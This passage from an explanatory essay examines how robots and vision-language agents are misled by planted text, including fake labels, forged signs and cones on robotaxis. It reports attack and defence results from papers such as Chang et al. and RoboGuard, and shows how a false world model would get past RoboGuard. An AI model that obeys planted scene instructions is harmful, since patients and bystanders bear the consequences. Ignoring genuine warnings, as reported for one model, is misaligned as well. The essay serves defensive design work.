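| Policy | Saline label on disinfectant | Swapped plates on rooms 214 and 241 | Fake "corridor closed" sign | Cost when every sign is honest |
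|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore all text in the scene | The robot cannot choose a bottle | No effect if the robot navigates by map | No effect | The robot drives into real closures and cannot fetch labelled goods |
| Believe all of it | The robot delivers disinfectant | The robot goes to the wrong patient | The robot detours or waits | None |
| Believe only warnings | The robot wants more evidence than the label | The robot wants more evidence than the plate | The robot detours or waits | Extra checks on every label and door |
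| Weigh the consequences | The robot checks, asks or delivers, depending on the costs | The robot compares the plate with its position on the map | The robot detours and looks up the closure | Some checks and some mistakes |

### Useful signs and harmful ones

Ignoring all text is the simplest policy, and it stopped every attack on Samarakoon and colleagues' sorting table. But many signs are true, and some protect people. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, measured how well agents tell genuine safety signs from an attacker's. They call the problem trust boundary confusion. Both kinds of sign reach the agent through the same camera, and nothing in the image establishes which may override the user.

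One way to classify a sign is by its consequences. A sign is helpful if acting on it produces a plan that meets the safety constraints, and misleading if acting on it makes the agent depart from the user's instruction or break a constraint. The same words can therefore be helpful in one place and misleading in another. A "turn right" sign is helpful in front of a roadblock, irrelevant if it directs drivers to a car park, and dangerous if someone has put it up beside a cliff.

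Chang and colleagues built paired tests from two kinds of task and evaluated 250 cases of the first and 100 of the second. In the first, a user asks an agent to edit a picture, for example to make someone's hair pink, while text in the picture either gives a different order or warns that copyright forbids changes. In the second, a household robot plans simple actions, such as putting a credit card on a shelf, while text in the scene either orders it to do something else with the card or warns that the paint on the table is wet. The basic attack placed small white text in the corner of the image, and the agent counted as following the text if its plan was closer to the text's goal than to the user's.

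The seven models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three small open models. Newer models have since replaced the four commercial ones. Most of the seven could read the text more than 80% of the time but often ignored it when planning. The table shows how often each model followed the signs, first with no defence and then with the one Chang and colleagues propose.

| Model | Followed misleading signs, no defence | Followed helpful signs, no defence | Followed misleading signs, defended | Followed helpful signs, defended |
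|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 65.0% | 0.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 45.3% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 9.3% | 3.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |

Without a defence, GPT-5 followed no misleading signs, so it would have appeared to be among the safest models in an experiment that measured only attacks. But it also ignored 96% of the helpful signs. A hospital robot built on it might read a real closure notice correctly and still drive past it.

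The proposed defence makes three model calls instead of one. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the image. The second, the judge, compares that list with the user's instruction and a set of safety norms, and rates the text helpful or misleading. The third writes the plan. The first two calls both matter. When Gemini listed the text without a judge, it followed 36.0% of misleading signs, up from 5.5%. When Claude judged the image without first listing the text, it followed no signs, whether helpful or misleading.

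Chang and colleagues compared this with existing defences in six tests, three of which used visible text to attack a picture-editing agent built on GPT-4o. The ranges below cover seven wordings of the text.

| Defence against visible text | Followed misleading signs | Followed helpful signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5–29% | 17–65% |
| Conventional text-recognition software | 1–5% | 24–36% |
| A model that transcribes the text first | 2–14% | 65–78% |
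| A filter that removes any embedded instruction or warning | 0% | 0% |
| Listing the text, then judging it | 1–5% | 81–100% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that the existing defences lose too many helpful signs. This is true of the filter, which removed all of them, but less so of transcription, which made the agent follow more helpful signs than it did with no defence, whatever the wording.

The other three tests used noise, tiny changes to an image that the researchers optimized with full access to the Qwen model. Compressing the image or reducing its range of colors blocked nearly all the misleading noise, but the agent then followed no more than 5% of the helpful signals. The filter let through 14% to 44% of the misleading images. The judge let through 34% to 56%, far worse than it did on visible text. Chang and colleagues consider noise less practical against robots than against software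 that receives image files. Noise made for one model also rarely worked on another.

### When the lie is plausible

The paper's main results are that the judge preserves over 95% of helpful signs and lets through about 3% of misleading ones. Four of the seven models in the first table above exceed 95%. The judge's accuracy scores in that test are all multiples of 0.4%, which fits the 250 picture cases but not the 100 household ones, so the table probably describes picture editing. Chang and colleagues report similar averages across both kinds of task combined.

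The kind of misleading sign matters more than the exact percentages. The misleading signs that the paper lists give orders that clash with the user's request, such as to discard a card that the user wants on a shelf. A judge can reject such an order by noticing the clash. A visitor's "corridor closed" sign doesn't clash with a delivery in that way, and it resembles the "road closed" sign that the judge correctly accepted in one of the driving demonstrations.

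Suppose the visitor's sign is a perfect copy and hangs where a genuine one might. A judge that accepts 95% of genuine closure signs would also accept 95% of these forgeries, because it cannot tell the two apart, as with the two storerooms that give the same readings. The 3% figure does not measure performance on such forgeries, because the test contained no false warnings.

A judge can reject a false fact when it has other evidence that contradicts it. Chang and colleagues repeated the drone-landing attack from *CHAI*, in which a sign falsely labels a roof as safe. In their version there were people on the roof. The unprotected Qwen model chose that roof, while the protected agent compared the sign with the people in the image and landed elsewhere. If the roof had been empty but too weak to bear the drone, nothing in the image would have contradicted the sign.

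In another demonstration, a robot arm had to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note warned that the paint was wet. The unprotected agent ignored the note. The protected agent raised an alert, and presumably would have done so even if the paint had been dry, because it assessed only the note. A false alarm would have caused only a short delay.

Chang and colleagues claim a two-layer security guarantee for their design. The first layer is that an attacker must deceive both the step that reads the scene and the step that judges it. But a plausible written lie works when the robot reads it correctly, so the attacker only has to deceive the judging step. The second layer uses randomized smoothing, which bases a decision on many randomly altered copies of an input and can then certify that small changes to the input will not alter the decision. This certification applies to noise within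 a fixed bound, so it does not cover a legible word on a label.

The design also lets an accepted sign replace the user's instruction, because once the judge rates the text helpful, the third call plans from the sign alone. A forged closure notice that passes the judge would therefore replace the nurse's errand as well as change the route, which undoes part of what channel separation achieved. A safer version would store "corridor closed" as a scene fact and keep the errand, so the worst result would be one of the detours already in the plan.

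The saline label is neither a warning nor an order, so it doesn't fit the judge's two categories well, but the robot needs it for the nurse's errand. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that complex fields such as medical robotics will need finer distinctions, and that wording that suggests official authority may fool the judge. They plan to study how people respond to the same signs.

### Believing only warnings

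Designers might let a robot accept any claim that makes it more careful, while requiring evidence for any claim that permits something. The robot would then stop for a handwritten "wet floor" notice but would not give a patient a liquid because of its label alone. A false warning could never make it deliver the wrong bottle. However, anyone could use false warnings to stop the robot from doing its job. If a visitor put disinfectant labels on every bottle of saline, the robot would not deliver any of them.

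Robotaxis have faced this problem on public roads. In July 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel was campaigning against the expansion of two driverless taxi services, Waymo and Cruise, in San Francisco. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reported that the group published a video showing that a traffic cone on the hood would disable a car. In an account published by the public broadcaster KQED, an organizer said they liked the image of a common cone defeating a car with billions of dollars of research behind it.

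The attack needed little equipment or time. A reporter for the local news site Mission Local (2023) followed four members on bicycles on the night of July 8. They gathered at about 9:30 p.m. with cones in their baskets and reached their third and final car at 10:40.

Reports disagree about why traffic cones stop Waymo cars. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, attributes it to a safety feature that treats the cone as active construction the car cannot pass. If so, the cone conveys a false fact about the scene, since there is no construction. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, describes the protesters as blocking the cameras, which would be a simpler kind of sabotage.

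The case they both cover is more recent. Waymo began service in Denver in September 2026, and by early December it had recorded at least 30 incidents involving one man. He reportedly stopped the cars with his own vehicle, put cones around them and threw eggs. Tangermann writes that Waymo's software treats cones as areas it must not enter. Because the man also blocked the cars with his own, the reports don't show how many the cones alone would have stopped. The district attorney's office declined to press criminal charges, so the usual deterrent was weak too.

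People can also hold a car in place without any false signal. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) recounts how a man punched the windows of an occupied Waymo in San Francisco for six minutes that January. The car would not move while he stood close to it, and the company's support staff told the passengers to stay inside. It drove away when he stepped back. The car had correctly detected a person in front of it, and its rule to stay put in that situation trapped the passengers.

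Ignoring cones would be worse. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger said his car drove through the cones at a real construction site on a freeway and then sped up. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June after its software failed to recognize ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. In November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways after three Waymo cars entered an active freeway closure near Burlingame. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

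The same company's cars stopped for false roadworks and drove into real ones within a few months. Better perception might reduce the second error, since the cars apparently failed to recognize the closures, but it would do less about a real cone placed to deceive them. Pressure from regulators to respect every cone may even make such deception more effective.

The hospital can limit the damage with its own list of closures. A robot that meets a "corridor closed" sign could detour at once and look the closure up on the way. If the closure isn't listed, the robot could report the sign for removal and tell the other robots to stop relying on it. The visitor would still cause a delay, but it would last minutes instead of continuing until somebody noticed the sign.

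### Putting a price on each mistake

A rule that favors warnings treats all warnings alike and all permissions alike. Designers can instead estimate how bad each mistake is. In the earlier example, 1% of bottles labelled as saline contain something else. On an invented scale with no units, where higher is worse, delivering the wrong liquid scores 1,000, weighing a bottle scores 2, and refusing to deliver scores 20. The score for refusing is the same whether or not the bottle is genuine, because either way the patient waits and someone has to fetch another.

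If the robot delivers without checking, the average cost is

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

If it weighs the bottle and refuses when the weight is wrong, it pays for the scale every time, for a refusal after 5.85% of weighings, and for a wrong delivery in the 0.1% of cases in which a swapped bottle passes:

2 + 0.0585 × 20 + 0.001 × 1,000 ≈ 4.2

Weighing therefore cuts the average cost by more than half. Now suppose the attacker fills every swapped bottle to the expected weight, so that 95% of them pass, as genuine ones do:

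2 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.0095 × 1,000 = 12.5

The robot now does worse than it would without a scale, because it does the extra work of weighing and refuses some genuine bottles, yet still delivers nearly all the swapped ones.

The best choice also depends on p, the share of labelled bottles that someone has swapped. The expected loss is 1,000p for delivering unchecked, 20 for refusing, and 3 + 117p for weighing against an attacker who ignores the scale. Weighing has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.3% and 14.5%. Below that range the robot should deliver unchecked, and above it the robot should refuse without weighing. Against an attacker who always matches the weight, the expected loss for weighing rises to 3 + 950p, and weighing is never the best choice.

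Real attackers may fall between these two cases. If a share m of the swapped bottles match the weight and p is 1%, weighing costs about 4.2 + 8.3m, which is less than 10 when m is below about 70%. A hospital can benefit from its scale without believing it is secure, but it needs some idea of how many attackers would make the effort to defeat it.

After all its checks, the robot should deliver the bottle only if the remaining probability of a swap is below the harm of refusing divided by the harm of a wrong delivery. Here that is 20/1,000, or 2%. Evidence too weak to justify delivery could still justify moving the bottle to another shelf, where the limit would be 50% if the harm of a mistake were 40.

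The stakes are different for the closure sign. Suppose a detour counts as a loss of 5 and driving into a closed corridor as a loss of 200. The robot should then take the detour whenever the sign has more than a 2.5% chance of being genuine, even though the sign may very probably be fake. This makes sense for one sign, but a visitor who puts up a hundred signs can cause a hundred detours. The figure of 5 also assumes that the detour is harmless, which it won't be if an attacker is using the sign to steer the robot toward a particular place.

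### Asking a person, or choosing something reversible

Instead of delivering the bottle or refusing, the robot could take it to a pharmacist, who tests the liquid. Assume this costs 8 and always gives the right answer, after which the robot refuses a swapped bottle as before. The robot could also leave the bottle in a locked tray at the nurses' station, where a nurse checks the seal and contents before use. Assume this extra step costs 3, and that a swapped bottle then costs 50 on average because the nurse nearly always catches it.

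| Policy | 1% swapped, weight not matched | 1% swapped, weight matched | This bottle is certainly swapped, weight matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver unchecked | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Weigh, then deliver or refuse | 4.2 | 12.5 | 953 |
| Pharmacist tests the liquid | 8.2 | 8.2 | 28 |
| Locked tray at the nurses' station | 3.5 | 3.5 | 53 |
| Always refuse | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Asking the pharmacist works better than weighing the bottle if the attacker has matched the genuine bottle's weight, and worse otherwise. If the robot weighs every bottle and sends only those that fail to the pharmacist, the average cost in the first column falls to about 3.6, because genuine bottles that fail the weight check still reach their patients.

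The locked tray does well in every column because it limits the harm from a false belief, though it doesn't make one less likely. The robot doesn't have to decide which scene is real, because using the tray is acceptable in any of them. This works only if the nurse does more than read the label, since that would just repeat the robot's mistake. The tray also loses its advantage if the patient needs fluid at once, because lost time can't be recovered.

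Average costs are a poor guide when an attacker has targeted this patient's bottle, as the last column shows. But a hospital that planned only for the worst case would choose "always refuse," which would make the robot useless. A better policy has a low ordinary cost and a worst case the hospital can accept. Here, that favors the tray and the pharmacist over the scale alone.

Asking people for help works less well when many robots ask at once, a limit the table does not show. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure and ask for remote help. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according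 to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

Because of the delays, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law and policy, notes in an analysis that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to fix if remote staff handle each car separately.

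An attacker could deliberately cause a surge like the one that night, which happened without anyone attacking the cars. Suppose a hospital has twelve robots and one pharmacist who needs three minutes per bottle. If a visitor disturbs enough labels to make all twelve ask at once, the last robot waits 36 minutes. The cost of asking, which was 8 in the example, would then rise above the cost of refusing. A robot that relies on people therefore needs to know how long the queue is and have a fallback that doesn't block a corridor while it waits.

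Asking a nurse to approve "saline, bottle 3" also achieves nothing if she is at her desk and cannot see the bottle. The robot learns more by asking someone who is holding the bottle a question such as "Is the seal intact?"

### A record for each fact

To apply different standards to different actions, a robot's software needs a record of the evidence for each fact. An entry that reads only "bottle 3: saline" isn't enough. A fuller record would store the value, its source, any corroborating evidence, when the robot obtained each piece of evidence, and who could have altered it. For a bottle from a dispensing cabinet, the record might look like this.

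| Source | Value | Time | Who could have falsified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera reading the label | Saline | 10:02 | Anyone who has handled the bottle |
| Scale, with the expected weight taken from the order | Consistent with saline | 10:03 | Anyone who could refill the bottle |
| Cabinet's release record | Saline | 10:01 | Pharmacy staff, or an intruder on the hospital's network |

The last column makes it possible to count independent sources properly. Let S be the set of sources that support a fact, and R(g) the set of sources that a group g could falsify. The hospital lists the groups it worries about, such as visitors, cleaners and network intruders. The robot may act only if no source contradicts the fact and

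S \ R(g) ≠ ∅ for every group g on the list

Whichever group is attacking, it must be unable to falsify at least one of the supporting sources. A bottle from an open shelf has only the first two sources, and a visitor could falsify both, so it fails. A bottle from the cabinet also has the cabinet's record, which a visitor can't alter, so it passes. It would fail if the hospital added pharmacy staff to the list of possible attackers, because a dishonest pharmacist could refill the bottle, label it and stock the cabinet with it. The hospital would then need a test by someone outside the pharmacy.

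Each action could have its own minimum.

| Action | Minimum support |
|---|---|
| Move a bottle to another shelf | The label |
| Leave a bottle in the locked tray | The label, because a nurse checks the seal and contents before use |
| Place a bottle at a bedside | A source beyond the reach of each listed group, and unbroken custody since that source recorded the bottle |
| Take a detour | Any sign, for ten minutes, and then only the facilities department's list |

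Time matters differently in each row. The cabinet's record from 10:01 stays useful while the bottle is in the robot's locked compartment, but becomes almost useless if the robot leaves the bottle on a trolley. The ten-minute limit on signs lets a robot react to a real spill that nobody has reported yet, while a taped notice stops affecting the robot once it has had time to look the notice up.

CaMeL and other software agents already tag values with their source, and the planner that doubted whether it was holding a book stored its uncertainty. It is unclear whether any working robot combines all five fields and bases its actions on them. The last field is the hardest to fill because no sensor measures who could have altered a bottle. Someone has to work that out from locks, shifts and visiting hours, and update it when a lock breaks. The records must also be kept outside the planner's control,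 or a false entry could come with false corroboration.

### RoboGuard and a false world model

Another way to limit a robot is to check its plans against safety rules. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which does this for robots with language-model planners. A designer writes general rules, such as not to harm people and to avoid hazardous areas. While the robot works, a second language model reads those rules together with the robot's world model, a graph of the objects and regions the robot has found and how they connect. Ravichandran and colleagues call this second model the root of trust because it never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't instruct it to ignore the rules.

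The root-of-trust model turns each general rule into precise constraints for the current surroundings. It writes them in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. If region 1 is hazardous, for example, it might write

G(!goto(region_1))

where G means "always" and the exclamation mark means "not", so the robot may never go to region 1. RoboGuard joins all the constraints with "and" into a single formula, φ_safe. Ordinary software then converts the formula into a finite-state machine and steps through the planner's proposed actions one at a time. If the sequence ends in an accepting state, the robot may carry out the plan. If not, RoboGuard discards the plan and returns φ_safe in its place. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the result always satisfies φ_safe, whatever the planner proposed.

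The tests of RoboGuard used jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the robot do harm. They covered seven harmful behaviors, such as colliding with a person or blocking an emergency exit, each phrased in ten ways and tried in three simulated environments. An automated method for writing jailbreaks made the unprotected planner produce harmful plans in 92.3% of trials, and RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%. An attacker who could see all of RoboGuard's internal workings reached 5.2%. The robot still completed every harmless task. On a real wheeled robot, the same kind of attack succeeded every time without RoboGuard and never with it.

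The remaining failures came from missing or wrong constraints. Attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the root-of-trust model reasoned step by step before writing the constraints, and 12.8% of the time when it did not.

None of these tests gave RoboGuard a false world model. In one of them, the attacker could see the world model but not change it, and succeeded 2.9% of the time. Ravichandran and colleagues state that RoboGuard needs an accurate world model, that a badly compromised one would cause safety failures, and that preventing this requires safeguards for perception.

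One RoboGuard demonstration shows how such a failure would happen. A real robot was told to find a person and collide with them. At first the world model contained no people, so RoboGuard wrote no constraint and let the robot explore, which was harmless. When the robot detected someone, the person was added to the world model and RoboGuard wrote a constraint that kept the robot away. If the robot had failed to detect the person, RoboGuard would not have written that constraint.

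RoboGuard's robot moves around and inspects things but doesn't handle bottles. These would be the likely results if a hospital extended the design to its delivery robot, though nobody has tested them.

| False entry in the world model | Constraint that RoboGuard would write | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Disinfectant listed as saline | None against delivering it | The plan passes, and the patient gets disinfectant |
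| An isolation room listed under an ordinary room's name | None against entering | The plan passes, and the robot enters |
| A clear corridor listed as a hazardous area | Never enter the corridor | The robot cannot complete a legitimate errand that needs the corridor |

In the first row, RoboGuard would work as its proof describes. The plan satisfies every constraint in φ_safe because the constraint that should have blocked it is missing. The second row is plausible because the prompt tells the root-of-trust model not to infer much from a region with a generic name. The third row is the same case as the cone on the robotaxi.

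Text from the scene could also reach the root-of-trust model, even though the user's words can't. The planner has an "inspect" command that queries a vision-language model about an object and may update the world model with the output. If that output repeats what someone wrote on the object, the root-of-trust model would receive the text as part of the description of the robot's surroundings.

A fact record would let the hospital reverse the default. RoboGuard's constraints forbid what the world model lists as dangerous, so a danger missing from the model is allowed. The hospital could instead require evidence of safety:

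G(place(bottle_3, room_214) → confirmed(bottle_3))

The arrow means "only if", so the robot may place bottle 3 in room 214 only if the bottle counts as confirmed. The checker would set "confirmed" from the fact record, using the minimum support for bedside deliveries, and neither the planner nor the root-of-trust model could change it. The mislabelled bottle has only its label as support, so it would stay unconfirmed and the robot would have to choose another action, such as leaving it in the locked tray, for which the label is enough. Genuine bottles supported only by their labels would go to the tray too, so the rule would inconvenience the hospital on every errand that starts at an open shelf.
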